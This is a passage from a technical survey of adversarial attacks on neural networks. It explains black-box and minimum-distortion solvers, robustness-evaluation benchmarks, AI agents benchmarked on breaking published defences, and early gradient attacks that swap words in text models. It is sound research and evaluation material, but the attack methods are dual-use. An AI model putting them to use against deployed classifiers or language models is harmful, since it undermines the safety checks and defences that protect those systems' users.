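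On networks without a defence, the Boundary Attack's bounds were about as tight as those from gradient attacks. Its median L2 distance was about 28% longer than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST but 14% shorter on CIFAR-10, and it was also shorter on three ImageNet networks. (These percentages compare the square roots of the squared distances that Brendel and colleagues report.) DeepFool also found shorter distances than the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whereas Carlini and Wagner had found the reverse. Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner code at its default settings, which may explain the difference.

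The Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million predictions per image on one ImageNet network, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradients. The Boundary Attack uses most of its predictions to test random moves, and it gains no information from rejected moves.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those rejected moves to estimate a direction. Their attack repeats three steps:

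1. Bisect the line between a misclassified point and the original to find the boundary.
2. Try a hundred or more small random moves from there, and average them, counting those that lead to a correct prediction as negative. The average points roughly straight across the boundary.
3. Take a large step in that direction, halving it if the model does not misclassify the result, then return to the first step.

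In the linear example from the first section, with score 3a + 4b − 10, suppose the search starts at (0, 0), which the model classifies as "no". Bisection towards the original point (4, 2) ends just past (2, 1), at a distance of 2.24. If the estimated direction is exact, the second round ends at about (2.42, 0.68), at a distance of 2.05, and the third at 2.02, close to the radius of 2. The large steps temporarily lead away from the original point, but each bisection ends on the misclassified side of the boundary, so the distance from there to the original point is a valid upper bound on the radius.

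Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks with equal numbers of predictions, or queries. These are the median L2 distances when any wrong class counted:

| Dataset | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
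| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet (ResNet) | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet (ResNet) | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

An evaluator who stopped HopSkipJump after 1,000 queries on ImageNet would have overestimated the median distance by a factor of at least 11. The attack had still not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a model with no gradients. It sets each MNIST pixel to 1 if its value is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, then passes the result to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

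Label-only searches can get stuck as well. Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image ended at two different adversarial examples, at similar distances. A randomised model's boundary shifts between queries, so bisection cannot locate it, and Chen and colleagues had to make their bisection coarser for one such defence. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by not locating the boundary exactly. If only one of two directions changes the prediction at a trial distance, the attack keeps that direction.

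### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, it would help to know whether it could have succeeded. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test this by altering the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists:

1. For a test image and a budget ε, draw random points well within distance ε of the image, and others at exactly ε.
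2. Keep every layer of the network except the last. Train a new last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the outer points in another.
3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if it does not. Each outer point is now an adversarial example at distance ε.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network and record whether it finds any adversarial example within ε.

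The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with about the same number of queries. If the random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

In the rounding example with ε = 0.3, we can plant an adversarial example at 0.53, which rounds to 0.5. Inner points between 0.68 and 0.98 round to 0.7 or more, so a new last layer with a threshold of 0.6 can separate them from the planted example. The gradient is still zero at the original input, 0.83, so a gradient attack misses the planted example and fails the test. The same test could be used on a minimum-distortion attack, which should report a distance of at most ε.

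Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Nobody had yet broken two of the defences in those 11. For one of these two, the original attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the altered networks. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With those statistics frozen and 75 gradient steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

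The other defence was a detector, and the original attack on it had targeted only the classifier. An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples escape detection; in the second, the detector's decision is reversed, so the attack must find examples that trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

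Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one case, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators also used it on images the model already misclassified, where changing the prediction sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not reveal this error because the altered network classifies every original image correctly.

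An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also scored below 95%, so even better attacks may exist. An attack that passes has found examples in a modified network, but it may not find the closest ones in the original. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore call passing the test necessary but not sufficient. A later section describes a planted-example test on a language model.

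Software errors can also weaken a sound method. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise an AttackBench comparison that scores each attack by how close it comes to the best results of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, APGD, a refinement of projected gradient descent, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the choice of loss and the number of restarts.

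### Automated attacks on published defences

Five years after writing that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, Carlini and Tramèr helped test whether language models could carry them out. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents, which use a language model to write, run and revise code. For each defence, an agent receives the paper and the code and has to produce adversarial images that defeat the defence.

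They filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, in which real defences had been rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible.

In March 2025 the best agent on the real research code broke 21% of those defences. The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), followed in July with higher scores:

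| Agent | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Best on research code, March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents, July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

So agents can automate at least part of the work. Models have improved greatly since July 2025, and current agents would probably break more defences. Agents may have broken some defences without analysing them much, since Carlini and colleagues note that searches without gradients can break many defences on their own. Agents may also have seen published attacks during training, although giving them the relevant attack paper did not raise their success rate much.

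A program can check each adversarial image by running the defended model on it, so a success can be confirmed without trusting the agent. A success may still be weak evidence about the defence at its best, because the benchmark sometimes uses simplified versions or poor settings. The 63% of research defences that withstood the strongest combination are not necessarily robust. Other researchers had already published successful attacks on some of them.

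Agents have since begun to design attack methods as well as apply them. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that agents given more than 30 earlier methods had devised stronger attacks on language models.

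## 2019 to 2026: faster solvers and tests of how close they come

In 2018 the Carlini-Wagner attack was still the standard way to find small L2 changes, but it needed tens of thousands of gradients per image. Most went into searching for c, the weight that balances keeping the distance small against changing the prediction. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) recorded the best c for each MNIST image. The values ranged from about 0.0005 to 32, and adversarially trained networks often needed larger ones. Because no single c suits every image, the attack has to search for one each time, which took more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

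Shortening the search loosened the bounds. With only 100 steps per image, the average L2 distance on MNIST rose from 1.40 to 1.59 when all the steps used one value of c, and to 1.74 when they were divided among four values.

### A radius in place of a weight

Rony and colleagues' own attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), has no c. It keeps a current radius ε and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to a chosen length, and add it to the change made so far.
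2. If the current image is adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Stretch or shrink the whole change until its L2 length is exactly ε, then clip the pixels to their allowed range.

The gradient determines only the direction of the change, and its length depends only on whether the current image is adversarial. With γ = 0.05, if the image at radius 1.0 is adversarial, the radius falls to 0.95. If the next image is also adversarial, the radius falls to 0.9025. If the one after that is not, the radius rises by 5%, to about 0.948.

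A success followed by a failure multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the radius shrinks by 0.25% every two steps when they alternate. In the linear example, where the boundary is at distance 2 from (4, 2), DDN starts with a radius of 1 and first crosses the boundary after 15 steps, at a distance of 2.08. Thirty steps later, it has an adversarial example at a distance of 2.002.

That example is easy because the gradient always points straight at the boundary. When the boundary curves, each gradient step also turns the change sideways, towards a closer part of the boundary. The turning stops where the boundary just touches the sphere of radius ε, because there the gradient and the change point the same way. This point is a local minimum of the distance, so DDN, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, can miss a closer example elsewhere.

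On MNIST, DDN's average distance after 100 gradients was within 5% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's after about 54,000. DDN's average was slightly shorter on CIFAR-10 (0.150 against 0.154) and clearly shorter on ImageNet (0.38 against 0.47), where DDN took ten minutes instead of 35 hours. But DeepFool's median on ImageNet was 0.27, while DDN's median never fell below 0.32, so DDN's bounds there may still have been loose. Part of the gap may arise because DDN's images were rounded to whole brightness levels.

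Faster solvers made it practical to train on minimum-distortion examples. Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and measured 67.6% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5, using the closest adversarial example that three attacks found for each image. Three years later, a newer search lowered the estimate for the same network to 65.5%.

That search was FMN (fast minimum-norm), which Pintor, Brendel and colleagues introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). It extends DDN's idea from L2 to L0, L1 and L∞. DDN forces every perturbation to length ε, which hampers the search under norms that favour changing few pixels, so FMN only trims perturbations that exceed ε. Under L0, for example, it keeps the ε largest changes and undoes the rest.

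FMN also uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy, because a saturated softmax affects the margin less. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it uses DeepFool's formula to set the radius to the length of the current change plus the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. In the linear example, this gives 10/5 = 2 immediately, while DDN has to increase the radius gradually from 1. After the first success, FMN shrinks and enlarges the radius as DDN does, but by smaller and smaller percentages, so the search settles near the boundary.

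Pintor and colleagues tested how much each attack depends on its settings. On an MNIST network trained against L∞ changes, they measured the median L1 distance first with the best settings for each image and then with the same settings for all images. The median rose from 2.95 to 4.18 for FMN and from 3.08 to 225.7 for FAB, a rival attack. Running FAB only with the same settings for all images would have made the network look extremely robust to L1 changes.

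### Following the boundary

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) builds on DeepFool, which ignores the original image after its first step. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, added a pull towards the original image:

1. Replace the boundary with each rival class by a flat plane, using the gradients at the current point, and pick the nearest plane.
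2. Find the point on that plane closest to the current image, and the point on it closest to the original image. Both must have valid pixel values.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, overshooting slightly to help cross the boundary.
4. If the new image is adversarial, record it and go back a tenth of the way to the original image before continuing.

The weight on the original image's point grows with the current image's distance from the plane, up to a limit of 10% in most of Croce and Hein's experiments. The weight is small near the boundary because the plane is a good approximation only close to the point where FAB computed it. Finally, FAB searches the line between its best example and the original image for a closer adversarial example.

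On the curved example, where the score is a² + 2b − 1 and the starting point is (1, 2), DeepFool stops at a distance of 1.84. With Croce and Hein's settings, FAB's first three adversarial examples are at 1.78, 1.73 and 1.72, approaching the radius of 1.69.

FAB has no step size to choose, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect it, because it applies DeepFool's distance formula to them. Croce and Hein showed the advantage on a published CIFAR-10 defence that kept 90.2% accuracy under projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. After they divided the logits by a million, which changes no prediction, the same attack cut accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step. FAB cut it to 0.3% without any adjustment.

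FAB resists gradient masking that comes from the scale of the logits, but on a model that rounds its input, as in the previous section, the gradient is exactly zero and FAB has no plane to project onto. Croce and Hein's conclusion that FAB does not suffer from gradient masking is therefore too strong.

It also needs more computation as the number of classes grows, because it computes a gradient for each one. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein therefore suggest a version that considers one likely alternative class per run.

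### A weight that corrects itself

ALMA, the attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), keeps the penalty but lets its weight change at every step. It uses a standard technique for constrained problems, the augmented Lagrangian, and minimises

d(x, x′) + P(h).

Here h is the logit margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which makes it independent of their scale. It is negative when x′ is adversarial. The penalty P is

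P(h) = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6 for h ≥ 0,
P(h) = μh/(1 − ρh) for h < 0.

The multiplier μ is the slope of the penalty at the boundary and serves the same purpose as c. The parameter ρ controls how sharply the penalty bends. After each step, the algorithm computes the slope of P at the current h and moves μ towards it. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125 at h = 0.5, where the attack has not yet succeeded, and 1/1.5² ≈ 0.44 at h = −0.5, where it has. So μ rises while the image keeps its class and falls once the image is adversarial, which lets the search reduce the distance.

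Using the new slope directly made the weight μ fluctuate, so in runs of 1,000 steps ALMA keeps 90% of the old μ and adds 10% of the new slope. In these two cases, μ would go from 1 to about 1.11 or 0.94. On one MNIST image, smoothing the weight reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

Rony and colleagues compared most of these solvers. The table gives median L2 distances, averaged over three networks per dataset, and the number of forward and backward passes through the network per image. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so they repeated it at different budgets to find the smallest one that worked.

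| Attack | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 passes | ImageNet distance | ImageNet passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.40 | 156,000 | 0.57 | 135,000 |
| DDN | 0.42 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| FAB | 0.41 | 12,000 | 0.35 | 27,000 |
| FMN | 0.40 | 2,000 | 0.36 | 2,000 |
| ALMA | 0.38 | 2,000 | 0.35 | 2,000 |
| APGD, repeated | 0.38 | 10,700 | 0.34 | 12,200 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack reached the same median distortions with a tenth of the steps. ALMA was not the best attack under every norm. For L1 on ImageNet, its median distortion was 12.1, compared with 7.6 for FMN, although FMN found no adversarial example for about 6% of images and ALMA found one for every image.

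ALMA's main advantage is that it can minimise almost any smooth distance, including measures of how different two images look to people. For one of these, the colour difference CIEDE2000, the existing specialised attack had a median distance of 2.72 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.78 for ALMA. Rony and colleagues traced at least part of this gap to that attack's code, which computed both the distance and its gradient incorrectly.

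### Counting changed values smoothly

To give a gradient method something to follow under L0, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed values with a smooth sum over the changes δᵢ:

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + …, with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, one of 0.03 as about 0.47, and one of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack adds the sum of these values, divided by the number of input values, to the logit margin. Once the image is adversarial, the attack sets the margin term to zero, so the gradient only makes the change sparser. If the image returns to its original class, the attack restores the margin term. The attack doesn't need a tuned weight between the two terms.

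On its own, the smooth sum leads to tiny changes in every input value, which is the worst possible result under L0. So after each step, σ-zero resets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly while the image is adversarial, and falls when it is not.

On one ImageNet network trained for robustness, σ-zero changed a median of 23 values and FMN changed 58, counting each pixel's three colour values separately. The closest competitor to σ-zero, an attack that starts from an adversarial image and follows the decision boundary towards the original, changed 31 and took 178 seconds per image, compared with six for σ-zero. On a CIFAR-10 network, the medians were 32 for σ-zero, 34 for that competitor and 52 for FMN.

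### When a fixed budget is the better choice

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the basic fixed-budget attack. It often starts from a random point within distance ε of the image. It then repeatedly takes a step along the gradient of the loss and, if the step goes beyond ε, returns to the nearest allowed point. APGD, the version in the table above, chooses its step size automatically.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks in sequence: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a scaled logit margin like ALMA's, FAB, and Square, a random search that needs no gradients. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models, relies on it. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, which prevents some mistakes but also keeps users from using more computation to get a tighter estimate. Scionis and colleagues add that its result doesn't show how much a better attack might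 lower it.

A fixed-budget attack is the natural choice when only one budget matters, such as when testing a claim of 60% accuracy at 8/255. It can stop as soon as it finds any adversarial example within that budget. PGD is also easy to adapt to unusual defences. Pintor and colleagues give this as one reason for its popularity, but they expect FMN to be as adaptable.

A minimum-distortion attack is usually better than a fixed-budget attack for plotting a whole robust-accuracy curve, or for finding a distance for each image to compare with a certified lower bound. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for every budget. Using one in a binary search to narrow a single image's distance from between 0 and 5 to a range 0.01 wide takes nine runs.

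Croce and Hein compared the two approaches at five budgets per network. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took almost nine hours for L2 or L∞, and FAB about three hours and 20 minutes with the same number of restarts. These are the average robust accuracies, where lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Norm | MNIST and CIFAR-10: PGD | MNIST and CIFAR-10: FAB | Restricted ImageNet: PGD | Restricted ImageNet: FAB |
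|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 49.5% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| L2 | 44.9% | 35.6% | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| L∞ | 46.1% | 45.5% | 26.9% | 27.8% |

On the small datasets, PGD failed badly under L1 and L2 against an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ changes. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD was slightly stronger in two of the three norms. Neither kind of attack is reliably stronger at a single budget.

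### Scoring attacks against the best known result

By 2024 there were so many solvers and versions of them that it was hard to tell which to trust. Researchers had tested them on different models, with different measures of success and unequal amounts of computation. *AttackBench* gives every attack the same limit on forward and backward passes and keeps the closest adversarial example each attack finds, even if the attack later moves away from it.

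It then takes the shortest distance that any attack found for each image. These distances give a robust-accuracy curve that is at least as low as the curve of any single attack. The score of an attack on one model is

score = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ₀ is the model's ordinary accuracy, and ε₀ is the distance at which the best combined curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's own curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the combined curve. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has area ρ₀ε₀, so it scores 0. An attack that matches the combined curve scores 1, or 100%.

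Suppose the smallest distances found by any attack for the five images from the first section are 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2. Then ρ₀ = 0.8, ε₀ = 2.2 and ρ₀ε₀ = 1.76. The area A* is the average of the five distances, which is 1. Another attack finds 0, 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 3.0. Its curve is counted only up to 2.2, so its area is (0 + 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 2.2)/5 = 1.08, and its score is 0.68/0.76, or about 89%. The poor result on the last image doesn't lower the score, because the best distance for that image is also 2.2. With a thousand images, one such case hardly matters.

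The benchmark covered 102 attack implementations on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues name four methods that consistently did best: σ-zero, DDN, APGD and PDPGD. PDPGD is a primal-dual method that, like ALMA, adjusts the weight of its penalty during the search. Each norm has its own ranking, so σ-zero, which handles only L0, and DDN, which handles only L2, are not ranked against each other. APGD scored well but needed more computation than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet. An attack with a mediocre average score may still find the closest adversarial example for some images.

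### Combining solvers

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues used this score to build ensembles of attacks. They ran seven minimum-distortion solvers on 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model and four norms. The solvers included σ-zero, DDN, FMN, ALMA and their own APGDmin, the version of APGD with a changing radius. APGDmin scales its step size with the radius, and at set points it halves the step and returns to the best example it has found.

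A greedy procedure used 17 of the models to choose the teams. Starting with no attacks, it repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average score most per extra query, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. It saved the teams at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. At 4,000 queries, σ-zero received 80% of the L0 budget, and the two versions of APGDmin together received 80% of the L∞ budget. DDN ranked high in 2025, but the L2 teams use ALMA, APGDmin and a primal-dual solver instead, probably because DDN found few examples that these attacks had missed.

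The remaining 13 models served as a test against AutoAttack. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. They also compared robust accuracy at the single budget AutoAttack normally uses. With 12,000 queries, the teams did at least as well as AutoAttack on this many models:

| Norm | Whole curve | Usual budget | Average robust accuracy at the usual budget, relative to AutoAttack |
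|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The clearest result is under L2, where the team lowered AutoAttack's estimate of one ImageNet model's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5% at the usual perturbation budget. Under L∞, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at its usual budget. It also needed fewer queries there, averaging at most about 7,000 per image at one budget on these models and sometimes only about 200.

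The L∞ result for whole curves is less certain than the count suggests. Where a curve falls steeply and then flattens, straight lines between measured points lie above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Several of the L∞ differences are only one or two tenths of a point, small enough for this error to matter.

Raising the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 increased the average score on the 13 models by only 1.1 points for L1, 0.7 for L2 and 0.3 for L∞.

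### Rankings under different distances

Scionis and colleagues then ranked the defences. For each image, they took the largest distance that the 12,000-query team needed on any of the models, and built a curve from these distances. A defence's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this one. The ranks of five CIFAR-10 models depend heavily on the norm:

| Model | Trained against | L0 rank | L1 rank | L2 rank | L∞ rank |
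|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C16 | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Each of the first four models does best under the norm it was trained for. Training against three norms did not make C9 strong in all of them. On ImageNet the rankings vary less between norms, and the same three models are among the top four under every norm.

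The method avoids choosing a single budget, but it still compares upper bounds, which cannot prove that one model is more robust than another. Taking the largest distance over all models also adds bias, because if the search does badly on one model for some image, the inflated distance can become part of the standard for the other models.

### What the reference leaves out

With 12,000 queries, the teams' scores average 98.9% for L1 and 99.6% for L2 and L∞ on the 13 test models. These scores measure closeness to the best result of the seven solvers and their variants, not to the true radius. If a new attack found much shorter distances, every existing score would fall even though the attacks had not changed.

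In the five-image example, suppose each true radius is half the best known distance: 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.75 and 1.1. The combined result of all the attacks scores 100% by definition, but it would score 47% if the same formula used the true radii. Nothing in the benchmark's data distinguishes this case from one in which the known distances are exact. Distinguishing them requires either exact distances, which researchers can compute only for small networks, or certified lower bounds close to the upper bounds.

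Agreement among many solvers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the solvers work in similar ways. Pintor and colleagues warned in 2021 that most attacks are small variations of one technique and tend to fail together. Every solver in the 2026 pool follows gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their teams cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. On the model that rounds its input, all seven would be stuck at the starting point. If a random restart found an example at more than twice the true radius, that distance would become the reference, and the attack that found it would score 100%. Scionis and colleagues suggest adding gradient-free attacks to the pool, which is possible because the score needs only a distance for each image.

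## 2016 to 2018: the first attacks on text and why pixel methods did not carry over

Most of the attacks described so far change an image gradually, moving it toward a new prediction. Text cannot change gradually, because an attacker can replace "good" with "terrific" but cannot move it part of the way there. A neural text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The rest of the network is a smooth function of those numbers, so an attacker can compute gradients with respect to them. The first gradient attacks on text computed these gradients, but then had to translate them into changes of words.

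### Choosing words by the signs of the gradient

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a recurrent network that sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time while updating an internal state. The attacked network's dictionary had 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers, so only about 10,000 of all possible lists of 128 numbers stood for a word.

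For a word with embedding x, the attack computes g, the gradient of the current class's score with respect to x. It then picks the dictionary word whose embedding z minimises

‖sgn(x − z) − sgn(g)‖,

where sgn keeps only the sign of each number. The ideal replacement has a lower value than x wherever a higher one would help the current class, and a higher value wherever that would hurt it. The attack replaces one word after another until the prediction changes.

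The attack succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. For one negative review that began "I wouldn't rent this one", replacing only "I" with "Excellent" changed the prediction.

The average of 9.18 is an upper bound on the average number of words that have to change, and probably a loose one. The published algorithm does not rank the words of a review by importance, so it may change words that hardly matter. It also uses only signs, which do not measure how far away a replacement is or how strongly each number affects the score. Many of the altered reviews are not grammatical English, and Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

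### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated how much each possible swap would raise the model's loss. They worked mainly on a model that reads characters. It represents each character by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place that belongs to that character and 0 everywhere else. Swapping character a for character b turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so the first-order estimate of the rise in the loss J is

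∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

For a model with embeddings, the chain rule gives the same estimate in another form. The derivative for word b's place in the one-hot vector is the dot product of b's embedding with ∇J, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimate for replacing a with b is therefore

(e_b − e_a) · ∇J,

which is the form that later papers such as *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) use.

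HotFlip estimates the effect of every swap at every position with one forward and one backward pass. Without these estimates, finding the best single swap in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 would require running the model 13,800 times. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising texts after each change and computes new gradients for each.

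On a classifier of news articles, HotFlip was allowed to change up to 10% of the characters and needed 4.18% on average. It succeeded on more than 90% of the articles even when success required the model to give the wrong class a probability of at least 0.9. The edits rarely misled people, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also used the attack to compare two kinds of adversarial training, one on shifted embeddings, which need not match any real character, and one on texts edited by HotFlip. The attack succeeded on 98% of texts against the ordinary model, 87% after training on shifted embeddings and 69% after training on edited texts. Training on shifted embeddings thus gave only limited protection against real edits, although the comparison favoured the model trained on edited texts because the test used the same kind of edit.

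Swapping whole words was much harder, because a swap can change what a text means. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the model ought to change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the two words to be the same part of speech and their embeddings to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out replacing very common words such as "the" and swapping between forms of the same word. Under these rules, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, covering 2% of the film-review sentences the model had classified correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the prediction for a harsh review. The other 98% may still have adversarial examples that they did not find.

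### Rounding to the nearest word

A simpler idea was to run an image attack on the embeddings and then replace each changed embedding with the nearest real word. Gong and colleagues (2018) did this with DeepFool and a fast gradient method in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*. They reported high-quality results but withdrew the paper two days later because it lacked crucial details.

Other researchers had less success. *TextBugger* (2018) tested the idea on three classifiers and two sets of film reviews. The fast gradient sign method with rounding succeeded on 25% to 41% of the reviews, and DeepFool with rounding on 24% to 35%. TextBugger's own attack succeeded on 80% to 95%, partly because it had more changes to choose from, including misspellings such as "fo0lish" for "foolish". The success rates don't distinguish attacks that rounding undid from attacks that had failed before rounding.

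Rounding does far less damage to images than to text, because brightness levels are close together. A changed embedding may be farther from the nearest other word than from its original word.

A perturbed embedding may also be so close to its starting point that rounding it to a token restores the original one. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) rounded slightly shifted embeddings and recovered the original token at every position on every task. Larger shifts can also fail. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that its adversarial embeddings consistently stopped working after rounding.

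Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, built such shifts from the directions towards the ten nearest words, to try to let a person interpret each shift as a word swap. But the model may classify a point partway towards a word differently from the word itself.

### Keeping the search on real words

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked models that translate or summarise text. They first tried to force chosen keywords into summaries of news sentences by rounding at the end of the search, but this failed on all 100 sentences. They then made rounding part of the search.

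Their objective resembles Carlini and Wagner's, with a loss for missing the goal and a penalty for distance. For a text of N words with embeddings xᵢ and changes δᵢ, the attack minimises

L(x + δ) + λ₁ · Σ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ · Σ min_w ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖,

where every xᵢ + δᵢ must be the embedding w of some word. After each gradient step, the attack enforces this by moving each changed embedding to the nearest word.

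The loss L depends on the attack's goal. When the goal is to change every word of the output, L is the sum of the original words' logit margins, one for each output position. As with Carlini and Wagner's κ, reducing a margin below a set negative value does not reduce the loss any further.

The term with λ₁ is a group lasso, which treats all the numbers in one word's embedding as a group. A squared L2 penalty is close to zero for small changes, so the attack could make one in nearly every word. The group lasso penalty grows in proportion to the length of each change, so many small changes add up to a large penalty. At each step, the attack shortens each δᵢ by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that amount. If the amount is 1, a change of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2), while a change of (0.3, 0.4) becomes zero.

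The last term pulls each changed embedding towards the nearest word, because the search would otherwise drift into regions with few words. The term is zero when the embedding is that of a real word, so it affects the search only between rounding steps.

These are the results for summaries of Gigaword news sentences, which average 30.1 words, and for English-to-German translation of image captions, which average 11.5:

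| Goal | Summaries: success | Summaries: words changed | Translation: success | Translation: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every output position | 86.0% | 2.17 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One chosen keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two chosen keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three chosen keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

Some of these changes are large. Inserting three keywords into a translation required changing 5.3 words, nearly half of an average caption. The counts may be higher than necessary, because Cheng and colleagues kept both weights at 1, whereas Carlini and Wagner searched for the best weight for each image.

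Cheng and colleagues argue that their examples keep the original meaning, because a sentiment classifier gave a different label to only 2.2% of 500 sentences. But sentiment is a poor test of meaning. In one example, the attack turned "nursing a respiratory infection" into "cops cops respiratory infection". They also conclude that these models are more robust than image classifiers. Their comparison does not establish this, because it sets word counts against pixel distances and the attacks' goals differ greatly in difficulty.

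### Why linear estimates fail over long jumps

An image attack can take a small step and recompute the gradient before the old one becomes misleading, but a word swap moves the whole distance to another word at once. *GlitchMiner* (2024) likewise notes that first-order estimates are most accurate near the point where the attacker computed the gradient.
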